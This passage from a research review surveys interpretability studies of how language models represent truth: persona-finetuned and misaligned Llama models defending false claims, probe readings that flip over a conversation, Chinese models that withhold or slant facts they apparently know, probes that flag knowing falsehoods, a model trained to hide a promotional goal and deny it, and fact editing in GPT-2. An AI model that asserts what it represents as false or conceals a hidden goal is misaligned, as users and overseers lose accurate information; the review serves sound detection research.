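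The change in truth scores does not depend on refitting the probe. When the researchers scored the misaligned Llama with the original model's probe and calibration, the lift for atrocity denial rose to +0.48. The amount of training does not explain the change either. A model trained on the same number of answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, had a lift of +0.17 on claims believed in her era and defended 3.3 percent of them. The misaligned model's figures were +0.44 and 45.8 percent.

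In behavioural tests, misaligned models defended and reasoned from false claims of every kind, including the geographical errors whose truth scores had hardly moved. Across the 13 categories, the rise in truth score did not predict how often a model reasoned from a claim. The training may have made the models more likely to defend anything they had just said, though Llama defended its falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56 versus 35 percent). For persona-finetuned models, probe scores and behaviour agreed somewhat better. Defence rates rose from about 7 percent for statements one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27 percent for those one standard deviation above it.

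### Factuality that flips during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes without any training. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They measured how well a factuality probe separated the answers:

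margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

A negative margin means that the probe rates the false answers as more factual. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it two examples of reversed answers made the margin negative for basic science questions. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers refitted it on data that included correctly labelled opposite-day examples.

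They then replayed conversations that other models had produced. In one, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the refitted probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than correct ones, while its margin on general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8 percent to zero, but its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect, though the labels there are more open to dispute.

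The readings changed with the model's role. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories about similarly strange subjects had much less effect, even though they put many false sentences into the context. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the readings part of the way back. The flips were also clear in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, but the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change.

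The topic of the conversation helps explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that role-play hardly moves truth scores. In the flipped conversations, the model had already argued for the claims that the researchers tested. Sturgeon's team gave the model a persona's biography or voice and then presented a scientific claim that usually had not come up. Those claims are in some ways more like the general science questions, whose margin also stayed fairly stable in Gemma. Length does not explain the difference, because opposite day took only three exchanges and the argument reversed the readings from one message to the next.

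The probes were also applied to different text. Sturgeon's team scored complete statements, usually presented by the user, while Lampinen and colleagues scored answers in the assistant's own turn, where the correct answer is easier to confuse with the one that suits the role. Including opposite-day examples separates these answers for one kind of reversal, but does not guarantee that they will be separated when the model plays a mystic. The position of the statement can't be the whole explanation, though, because moving statements into the assistant's turn did not substantially change the results for historical personas.

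The two sets of results are therefore probably compatible, but no one has tested them together. A direct comparison would have the same model play Darwin and argue for the aether over several turns, then apply both probes to the aether and to claims it had not discussed. In a related experiment, *Not One Belief* (2026) followed a fixed probe in Qwen 2.5 7B after the user spoke again. The probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept, which suggests that commitment affects the reading.

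Lampinen and colleagues interpret the alternation as role-play, not as a change in what the model knows. That seems the best interpretation of the two-sided argument. But this flexibility makes a single probe reading in the middle of a conversation poor evidence of belief, because the reading might reverse if the model played a different role in the same conversation. The effect of steering can also reverse. A direction that made Gemma answer "yes" more often to the chakra questions in a fresh context made it answer "no" more often after the conversation about chakras.

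### Keeping a reported belief apart from reality

A model that summarises the news has to represent other people's claims without asserting them itself. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) showed that linear probes can decode a story character's beliefs from a model's activations. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the parts of the computation that keep such a belief separate from reality.

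Researchers gave models of 7 and 14 billion parameters short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then used training to find small subspaces, sets of a few directions, that changed the answer when copied from one text to another. Copying the subspace that held the colour changed the answer about reality almost as much as the answer about Anna. A different subspace, at the end of the question, controlled whether the model gave the real colour or the one Anna believed the cup to be. Copying it from a text about a belief made the model switch from the real colour to Anna's every time, without importing the other text's colour. When the researchers removed this subspace from OLMo-2 7B, the model's accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 95.6 percent to zero.

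If models handle attributed news in the same way, they could represent "democracy" similarly in "China is a democracy" and "Chinese state media say that China is a democracy", and use the attribution only when a question required it. An experiment that intervened only at the word "democracy" could miss the separation. The representation of that word may still contain information about the attribution, since in one model an ordinary probe at the colour word could tell belief from reality perfectly. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found that subspaces trained on one kind of context, such as belief, fiction or the past, also controlled the others. Its texts included reported speech, but all the claims were about things like the colour of a cup. The models had no prior opinion about the cup, whereas they might have one about China.

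### When the claim's truth gets in the way

A model's prior knowledge interferes with how it handles reported belief. In the KaBLE benchmark, a user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tests ten open models on 500 true and 500 false claims, with 18 different phrasings in place of "believe".

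With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true. The gap rose to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false. The five largest models did well when the user was 80 percent confident of a false claim, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when the user was 100 percent confident.

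By default, the models often judged whether the user's belief was true instead of reporting it. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43 percent of responses mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, these responses were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the rest. Adding an instruction showed that this checking was a cause of the errors. When the researchers told the models that their job was not fact-checking, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent, averaged over four phrasings including "believe" and "think". When they told the models to check the facts, it fell to 37.2 percent. These results indicate that most of the models were able to report the user's belief, even when they failed to do so.

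Nguyen and Salim also intervened on attention. In nearly all the models, the last token of the prompt attended more to a false claim when the model went on to answer wrongly. They reduced this attention by adding a negative number α to the scores that link each answer token to the words of the claim:

new attention score = old attention score + α

With α = −2, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at confirming that someone believes a false claim rose from 59 to 71 percent. Its accuracy at judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83 to 80 percent, so it had not just become more inclined to say yes. None of the other nine models clearly benefited, and the smallest Llama got worse. Attention to the claim seems to cause the error in Llama 3.1 8B, but that model may not be typical.

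This failure is almost the opposite of absorbing propaganda. A model that fact-checks by default might answer "no" when a user asks whether Beijing describes China as a democracy, because it rejects the description. A researcher would be wrong to count that answer as missing knowledge of the official line. Two of the phrasings, "I was told" and "I read online", are fairly close to how people pass on news, but none of the phrasings named a government or a newspaper, and all the claims had clear-cut answers.

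### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

To confirm a speaker's belief, the model has to report what the speaker has said about it. A harder test is whether the model treats asserting something as normally committing the speaker to believing it. G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. It sounds absurd because the speaker is asserting the first half. If the speaker were only reading that half from a worksheet, the sentence would make sense.

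Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 such sentences. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences but more often than contradictions, as people do. Setting the sentence in a classroom where the speaker reads the first half aloud raised acceptance by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 when the models reasoned before answering. The same setting raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 15 points, or 6 with reasoning. The models thus treated the same words differently depending on whether the speaker was vouching for them.

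The researchers then asked what rule the models expect speakers to follow. They described a speaker's situation s and asked how likely the speaker was to say each of four sentences u. For comparison, they calculated the choices of an ideal speaker:

S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / N(u)

A(s, u) is 1 if a rule of assertion permits sentence u in situation s, and 0 otherwise. N(u) is the number of situations in which u is literally true, so the speaker prefers more informative sentences. One rule permits people to assert only what they believe, and another permits only what their evidence supports.

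The rules give different results for someone who has seen good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still can't believe it. Under the belief rule she may say the walkway is not safe, while under the evidence rule she may say it is safe and even add that she does not believe it. The speakers described by Qwen, Gemma and Claude Haiku models mostly fitted the belief rule. Those described by the K2 models fitted both rules equally well when the models reasoned first.

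A consistent listener would use the same speaker to work backwards from a sentence to the situation, weighting each situation by its prior probability P(s):

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Most of the models did not do this. With reasoning turned on, models in the listener role still considered possible between 27 and 58 percent of the situations they had ruled out for a Moore sentence in the speaker role, depending on the model family. Their written reasoning suggests that they relied on what they remembered about the paradox. Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their traces, and without further context most traces simply applied a remembered rule that the sentence is odd. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

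The classroom result is encouraging for work on propaganda, because a newsreader who recites an official script is in a similar position to the pupil. But none of the study's twelve situations included a spokesperson who asserts an official line without believing it. A listener who expects people to assert only what they believe could take such a spokesperson to be sincere. The study also concerns a fictional speaker, not the model's own assertions. A persona-finetuned Llama asserts Darwin's errors, as an actor might, while the truth probe still places them below the midpoint. Its judgement of Moore sentences would not tell us whether it also asserts claims about China that the probe places below the midpoint.

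### From the aether to official claims

The persona results make it plausible that a model could adopt the voice of a Chinese state newspaper without treating the newspaper's claims as true. However, modern text mentions the aether mostly as a mistake, so a model is trained on many clear corrections before it plays Darwin. Official claims, by contrast, still have defenders, and many pages repeat them without attribution. A persona that draws on such text might change the truth scores more, or the scores might already be high before the model adopts the persona.

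Researchers could adapt the design fairly directly by replacing the era-believed and era-false statements with false claims that a government makes and equally familiar false claims on the same subjects that the government rejects. For Katyn, "Germany carried out the massacre" is the old Soviet claim, and a false accusation against Poland's allies could serve as the match if it were well enough known. Researchers would have to calibrate the probe separately in each language and test it both in a fresh conversation and after the model had argued the government's case. If the probe's reading changed only after the argument, role-play would be the more likely explanation.

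The same measurement would be useful on the versions of Llama 2 that Waight's team trained on scripted news. That training used tens of thousands of articles, compared with 300 answers in persona finetuning, and never told the model to play a role. If the measurement rose more for official claims than for matched falsehoods, and the model also used those claims in further reasoning, that would be evidence that the articles had changed more than how the model writes.

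## Chinese models trained to censor: what they recognise, know and say

Models from Chinese developers repeat official claims about current political disputes without anyone telling them to play a role. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's model Qwen3 how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions. It usually answered that the government protects them, and only occasionally answered truthfully. Many Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download them and examine their activations.

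Such an answer could come from pretraining or post-training. Chinese pretraining text contains a lot of state-coordinated news, and Llama 2's answers became more favourable when Waight's team trained it on such news. As Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, government measures from 2023 also require Chinese developers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, which they can do in post-training. A finished model reflects both stages, so a slanted answer from Qwen is not in itself evidence of how state media affected its weights.

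### Refusals that imitation does not explain

Some of the models' refusals look more like a policy than an imitation of state media. Liu's team wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government so that each request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request was about China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering would support the government. A model that had only learned to imitate state newspapers should readily announce a patriotic rally. The pattern matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could mobilise people.

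The models also refused some plain criticism, although they could tell criticism from organising when the researchers asked them to classify the requests. So a refusal does not necessarily mean the model could not distinguish the two.

Liu and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their experiments which stage of training produced these refusals. Their broader comparison of countries was also inconclusive. The gap in refusals between four Chinese and four American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones, but about a quarter of the ways to split those eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large.

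A hosted chatbot may also have a separate filter that blocks some answers, and those blocked answers would not be evidence about the model itself. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan, Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, censors in more than one language and passes the behaviour on to models trained on its outputs. The Taiwan study therefore attributes the censorship to choices made in training and not only to a filter.

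### Recognising a sensitive topic

To censor only some topics, a model has to recognise them. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) looked for this recognition in nine open models from five developers, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini for comparison. The main test used 24 prompts on subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xi Jinping, and 24 matched prompts on subjects unrelated to the Chinese Communist Party. A linear probe classified all 48 prompts correctly in every model and at every layer examined.

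As Frank shows, this perfect score means almost nothing. Probes were equally perfect at telling questions about food from questions about technology. In Qwen3-8B, they even reproduced labels that Frank had shuffled at random. To see why, put the activations into a matrix X with 48 rows, one for each prompt, and 4,096 columns. A perfect probe needs weights w such that:

Xw = y

Here y is the list of labels. This is a system of 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless some rows are linear combinations of others, it has an exact solution for each of the 2⁴⁸ possible ways to label the prompts.

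A probe needs to be tested on prompts it has not seen, and on these, probes with shuffled labels fell to about 50 percent accuracy. Frank then trained probes with the real labels on five of the six sensitive subjects and tested them on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was between 94 and 100 percent in the eight models tested. The models' activations on questions about Tiananmen therefore share something with those on questions about Tibet or Hong Kong.

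The held-out groups are still small. The paper gives their size as two to eight prompts, although a score of 94 percent on Tiananmen is only possible with at least 16. Frank also chose the best layer after seeing the results. At their best layers, accuracy was 95 percent for GLM-4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and 99 percent for Phi, but averaged over a range of middle and later layers it was only 79 and 83 percent.

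The probes may also be detecting only whether a question is about China. The sensitive subjects all concern China, while the control prompts do not concern its ruling party, so a probe of this kind could pass all of these tests. Harmless questions about Chinese cooking or geography would have made better controls. Phi's high score fits this explanation, since Microsoft had no obvious reason to train it to recognise what the Chinese government finds sensitive. However, Phi could have learned from ordinary web text which topics China censors.

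Frank's main example of recognition without censorship is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Probes could identify sensitive topics in Yi too, but it refused none of the English prompts and only 6.2 percent of the Chinese ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Frank left Yi out of the main results because of data problems and reports only its refusal rate. A model can follow the official line without refusing, so Yi may censor more often than it refuses.

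### Different answers to the same questions

Models that recognise the same topics respond to them very differently. Human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models and could put an answer in more than one category:

| Model | Accuracy of the probe on held-out subjects | Accurate answers | Propaganda | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 3% | 94% | 12% |
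| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 94% | 0% | 78% | 41% |
| GLM-4-9B | 95% | 88% | 0% | 3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 34% | 9% | 59% |

Neither the probe's accuracy nor the developer's country predicts what a model writes. GLM-4 is Chinese and gave by far the most accurate answers. The two models that wrote the most propaganda are closely related, because DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter version by training a Qwen2.5 model on the outputs of a larger model, a method called distillation. A second reviewer mostly agreed with the first about propaganda and accuracy, but much less about evasion.

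GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English. In Chinese, it refused some questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship, and many of its other answers leaned towards the official account. This is fairly good evidence, obtained without changing the model's activations, that a model can have information about an event and still withhold it. A model could store facts partly by language, but ignorance would more naturally lead to mistakes than to refusals.

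### From refusals to slanted answers

A refusal at least tells the user that something is missing. In Alibaba's newer models, Frank found no outright refusals but strongly slanted answers. An automated judge rated answers to 16 Chinese prompts from 1, for neutral, to 5, for pure party talking points:

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
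| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose before they disappeared, and the slant was already strong in 2024, so slanted answers did not steadily replace refusals. The judge, a Gemini model, may also exaggerate the slant. In a different set of answers, it labelled 43 as politically evasive, but a human reviewer agreed on only 14. Still, it did not find slant everywhere, since every model scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University.

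*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a similar trend in models that accept images. It collected 21,708 answers from nine models and scored refusals separately from answers that advance the government's narrative. Over four generations of Qwen, refusals fell and official framing rose. The models also grew from 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest has a different architecture, so the trend may not be entirely due to how Alibaba trained them to handle politics.

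Official framing was most common, at 36.5 percent, when the researchers asked the model to introduce a person or event by name, without an image. With some famous political images, it persisted even when the image was reduced to a silhouette. The framing therefore seems to depend on recognising the subject rather than on details in the picture.

Information can also disappear between a model's reasoning and its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compares the two in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. Only 12 requests (1.9 percent) led to an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 topics (11.1 percent), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of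 them. This never happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China. Counting words is a crude measure, since an answer can discuss a topic in other words or name it without giving useful information. But the paper's examples include answers that were plainly about something else.

Refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of censorship. A developer could reduce them to zero by training the model to recite the official account instead.

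### Removing the direction for sensitive topics

If a model's recognition of a topic triggers censorship, removing the relevant direction should change its answers. Frank computed this direction by subtracting the average activations on control prompts from those on sensitive ones. According to the paper, three of the four models tested then answered accurately. The pooled results are much less impressive:

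| Answers, out of 32 | No intervention | Sensitive-topic direction ablated | Harmful-request direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly accurate | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Ablating the sensitive-topic direction raised accuracy from 46.9 to 53.1 percent, a difference of two answers. Ablating a separate direction, which distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, worked about as well, with 25 answers at least partly accurate, compared with 24 for the sensitive-topic direction and 20 without any intervention. So these results do not show that the sensitive-topic direction in particular was suppressing the facts. The pool also included models with little censorship to remove, such as Phi.

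After ablation, only 1 percent of the 96 answers from the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, were accurate, while 39 percent described the wrong event and 20 percent gave the wrong date. The model replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period of permitted criticism under Mao, with Waterloo.

Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B's knowledge of these events is entangled with the signal that triggers censorship. But the direction is the average difference between prompts about Chinese politics and prompts about other things, so it probably also represents the subject itself. Removing it could prevent any model from identifying what the question was about.

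The strength of the intervention is another problem. Frank's formula includes a factor α:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

The component along v changes from h · v to (1 − α)(h · v). Ordinary ablation is the case α = 1, but Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. At α = 8, the component becomes seven times as large and points the other way, so the intervention steers the model strongly away from the topic. Errors under such conditions may reveal little about how the model normally stores facts. However, ablating the harmful-request direction in the same model produced no wrong events in 48 answers, so not every strong intervention causes such errors.

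Some evidence suggests that the direction affects refusals. In Qwen3-8B, ablating a version computed from eight topics reduced refusals from 23.6 to about 18 percent, while ablating unrelated directions changed the rate by at most 2.8 points. Frank reports larger effects for a direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone, but chose α and tested it on some of the same prompts. A rerun with separate prompts was inconclusive because Qwen3-8B refused none of the ten new test prompts even without ablation.

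Frank's survey of 46 models shows how misleading small samples can be. With eight prompts, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, appeared to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than matching Western ones, but with 32 prompts the difference was 9 points. For Baidu's ERNIE, the difference went from −50 to +74 points. The ablation results are based on 32 answers pooled from several models, so they could easily change as much with a larger sample.

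So the ablations are only weak evidence that knowledge and output policy are separate. They also test only whether a model can state facts about an event, not whether it treats the official account as false. A model might have learned both accounts and have no consistent way of choosing between them.

### Do the models represent their own answers as false?

A more direct test is whether a model, or a probe on its activations, can tell its censored answers from its truthful ones. Casademunt's team generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, including Tiananmen and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using ten to develop their methods and 90 for testing. For the 90 test questions, they compiled more than 1,500 reference facts from the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, an American model, and had a second American model check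 the facts.

The researchers then showed each of two Qwen3 models its own earlier answers, as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. The Qwen3 models judged this nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini, although they had written the false answers themselves. Their remaining errors therefore probably come more from limited ability or ambiguous answers than from censorship.

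Asking a model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased gave less consistent results. The 32-billion-parameter model did fairly well but reported more errors than it had made. The 8-billion-parameter model reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The difference between methods suggests that a model's role when judging a claim affects its judgement, even when the claim stays the same.

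Casademunt and colleagues also tested probes trained on unrelated material. Both examples in each training pair contained the same sentence, such as "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale," but in one the user had asked for accurate information and in the other for false information. Because the sentence does not change, the probes learn to detect something closer to whether the model is supposed to be lying than to whether the sentence is true. They separated truthful from censored answers nearly as well as the smaller model's own judgement did, and somewhat less well than the larger model's.

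This worked even though none of the political questions told the model to lie. The model's activations when it gives an official-sounding answer apparently have something in common with its activations when it follows an instruction to lie. We would not expect this if the model represented the official claims as ordinary facts. The training sentences had nothing to do with China, although the researchers used the ten development questions to help choose among versions of the probe.

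In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used the same 90 questions but much more training data. They built a collection of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a falsehood. In most cases, the conversation itself or common knowledge shows that the statement is false. They trained four kinds of probe on these conversations and tested them on political answers from six Chinese models. On all but the smallest model, every probe reached an AUC of at least 98 percent, so it almost always gave a false answer a higher falsehood score than a truthful one.

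The researchers made this task easier by keeping only clear cases. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to contain a falsehood. The researchers counted answers above 90 as false and those below 10 as truthful, and discarded the rest. Many slanted answers mix accurate facts with omissions and would presumably score in the middle. Casademunt's team also excluded answers on which its measures of honesty disagreed.

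The paper defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false. One of its tests of belief is whether the model gives the opposite answer when it isn't under pressure to lie. For a set of general knowledge questions, the team first established what the model would answer in a neutral setting. For the political questions, however, the labels came from Claude's judgement that an answer was false. The high scores therefore show that the probes can separate false political answers from true ones, but the conclusion that the model knew the truth depends partly on the other evidence.

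That evidence is reasonably strong for these questions. The models sometimes answered them correctly, and Casademunt's team used general techniques to bring out many facts that the models usually withheld. But the choice of questions limits the conclusion, because the team preferred ones that drew a mix of true and false answers, so the models were likely to have the relevant knowledge. On a more obscure subject, where most of the training text came from the state, they might have no better information to withhold.

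Another experiment by Hollinsworth's team shows that the result could depend on the character a model adopts. They trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. A probe flagged 94 percent of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2 percent of the same denials to free customers. This makes sense, since the denial was true of the model's behaviour towards free customers.

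If questions in Chinese bring out a character that treats the official account as true, a probe might also fail to flag the answers. The examples Casademunt's team published are in English, but Frank found the strongest slant in Chinese, so applying the same probes to answers in Chinese would be particularly useful.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that larger versions of Qwen3.5 produced fewer politically motivated falsehoods, so the completely slanted answers from the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions Frank tested may not be typical of the whole family. The 397-billion-parameter version still scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty in Casademunt's tests, but that score also penalises missing facts, so a model can score low without saying much that is false.

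### Skipped reasoning

In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, censorship also shows up as skipped reasoning. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested three such models, all built on Qwen2.5, with 1,455 politically sensitive prompts. The models skipped their reasoning on 60 to 75 percent of these prompts, but on at most 5 percent of harmful requests, such as those for help with crimes.

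When the models refused sensitive prompts, they almost always did so without any reasoning. In another 33 to 44 percent of cases, depending on the model, they skipped their reasoning but still answered. These answers often followed the government's position, particularly when a question challenged China's territorial claims. The percentages would probably be lower for ordinary political questions, because one of the prompt collections consisted of questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused.

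The researchers measured this behaviour by comparing the probability that the model would end its reasoning immediately with the probability that it would begin:

score = P(stop) − P(start)

They used these scores to weight the activations and compute a direction for skipped reasoning. Steering away from it made the model reason more often and changed its answers. Without steering, the model gave China's official position on Taiwan. With steering, it acknowledged that the issue is complicated, and with stronger steering, it recognised Taiwan as an independent country.

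As with partisan steering, the last answer isn't necessarily the model's real opinion, because changing the steering strength changes the answer. Whether Taiwan is a country also depends partly on definitions, as does whether China is a democracy.

### A feature for the official line

Steering with a direction that represents refusal or skipped reasoning cannot show how a model represents the official narrative itself. A crosscoder may come closer. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once, learning features that help reconstruct both models' activations on the same text. Researchers can then look for features that one model has and the other lacks.

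Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In simplified form, the activations of models A and B are:

x_A ≈ sum of f_i a_i over the shared features and A's own features

x_B ≈ sum of f_i b_i over the shared features and B's own features

Here f_i is the strength of feature i in the text, and a_i and b_i are its directions in models A and B. Because A's own features cannot help reconstruct B, training favours using them for things that only A represents in that way.

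By comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, researchers found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen. Adding the feature's direction made it write propaganda, and subtracting that direction made its answer more truthful. Across 30 prompts, another model rated Qwen's answers as more aligned with the party as the steering increased. The direction had almost no effect when translated for use in Llama. Llama had its own feature that produced claims of American superiority.

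The feature seems to represent a position on China, not propaganda in general. When the researchers steered Qwen on questions about other countries, it began to write about the Chinese Communist Party. The feature therefore seems more likely to influence the model's viewpoint and choice of subject than to mark particular claims as true. It affected both refusals and slanted answers, so the two may share part of their representation in this model.

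Several narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese loans to poorer countries. These were less reliable, appearing in only two or three of five training runs, whereas the broad feature appeared in all five. The researchers already expected to find ideological features and selected promising ones for testing, so the search wasn't entirely open-ended. They describe most of the features the method assigned to a single model as uninformative about that model's behaviour.

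Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model, but this only partly replicates the result, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B. They also emphasise that a feature exclusive to Qwen does not mean Llama lacks knowledge of the party's positions. Llama may represent them along different directions.

Refusals may depend on more specific parts of Qwen3-8B. A follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), identified an attention head in layer 17 that appears to start the refusal process and later heads, especially in layers 22 and 23, that strengthen it. Feed-forward layers supplied about 23 percent of the direct contribution. The study measured refusals, so it is not known whether these components also produce slanted answers.

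### Pretraining or post-training?

The best way to separate the two stages would be to compare a base model with its post-trained version, but few of these studies do so. Jiralerspong and Bricken say their method had trouble with such pairs in early experiments, and they make no claim about which stage produced the features they found.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) offer indirect evidence in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train a reference model to reproduce the activations of the model being tested on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Any topics that the tested model responds to in a special way should stand out. They used this method to look for political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek model of the same size.

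A ranking of 518 groups of prompts by how much the activations differed placed the relevant groups for Qwen2.5 much higher than chance would. The ranking scored 0.54, where 1 is perfect and random orders averaged 0.16. But only two groups counted as relevant, and a second measure of the difference scored just 0.30. The result suggests that Qwen2.5 processes these topics in a way the reference model did not learn from ordinary prompts. It doesn't show which stage of training is responsible, and the method measures how much the activations differ, not what they represent.

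Frank's GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 results allow a more direct comparison, because Frank describes the two models as having the same architecture but different post-training. In Chinese, GLM-4's average slant was 1.08 and GLM-Z1's was 3.75. If the two also shared their pretraining, post-training must have caused most of the difference. Post-training is also the most likely place for DeepSeek's distilled models to have learned to skip their reasoning on political questions, because models mainly learn the reasoning format there.

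Post-training does not seem to fully explain the censorship. Casademunt's team considered using a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but found that it gave far fewer false answers than the original R1. They suggest this may be because Llama had no censorship of its own. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, by contrast, often followed the official line. Different teams tested the Llama and Qwen models, using different questions, but the comparison suggests that the same teacher affects a student model differently depending on what the student has already learned.

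The effect of language may have more to do with pretraining. In the image study, asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing in every model, including the two from outside China. Yang and colleagues describe this with a formula that is roughly:

log(p / (1 − p)) = m + c

Here p is the probability of official framing, m depends on the model, and c is zero for English prompts and about log 3 for Chinese ones. A model that uses official framing in 10 percent of its English answers would use it in 25 percent of its Chinese answers. One that uses it in 2 percent of its English answers would use it in about 6 percent of its Chinese ones.

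Meta, which made one of the two non-Chinese models, had little reason to teach it the Chinese government's views. The increase in that model therefore probably comes from Chinese training text, and a similar increase in Qwen could have the same source. Overall, the Chinese models used official framing 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the non-Chinese models, depending on the judge. That difference could come from post-training or from a larger share of mainland Chinese text in pretraining.

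## Editing facts and implanting false accounts

Researchers who examine a finished model such as Qwen have to guess which texts taught it an official claim. They can avoid this by putting a false claim into a model themselves and checking how the model then represents and uses it. Early attempts changed one fact in one layer, while later ones implanted whole false accounts, which are closer to what a state newspaper publishes.

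### Tracing a fact to a layer

Feed-forward layers often help recall facts, and Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find out which ones matter. Their method, causal tracing, runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through GPT-2 XL three times:

- a clean run, in which the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers save its activations
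- a corrupted run, in which they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer
- a restored run, with the same noise but with one saved activation put back

The activation's effect is then:

effect = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the feed-forward layers' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's contributions recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention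 later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

To test this, they tried to rewrite a fact in one of those layers. They treated the layer's weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value Wk, representing what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a value v that would make the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix to:

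W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

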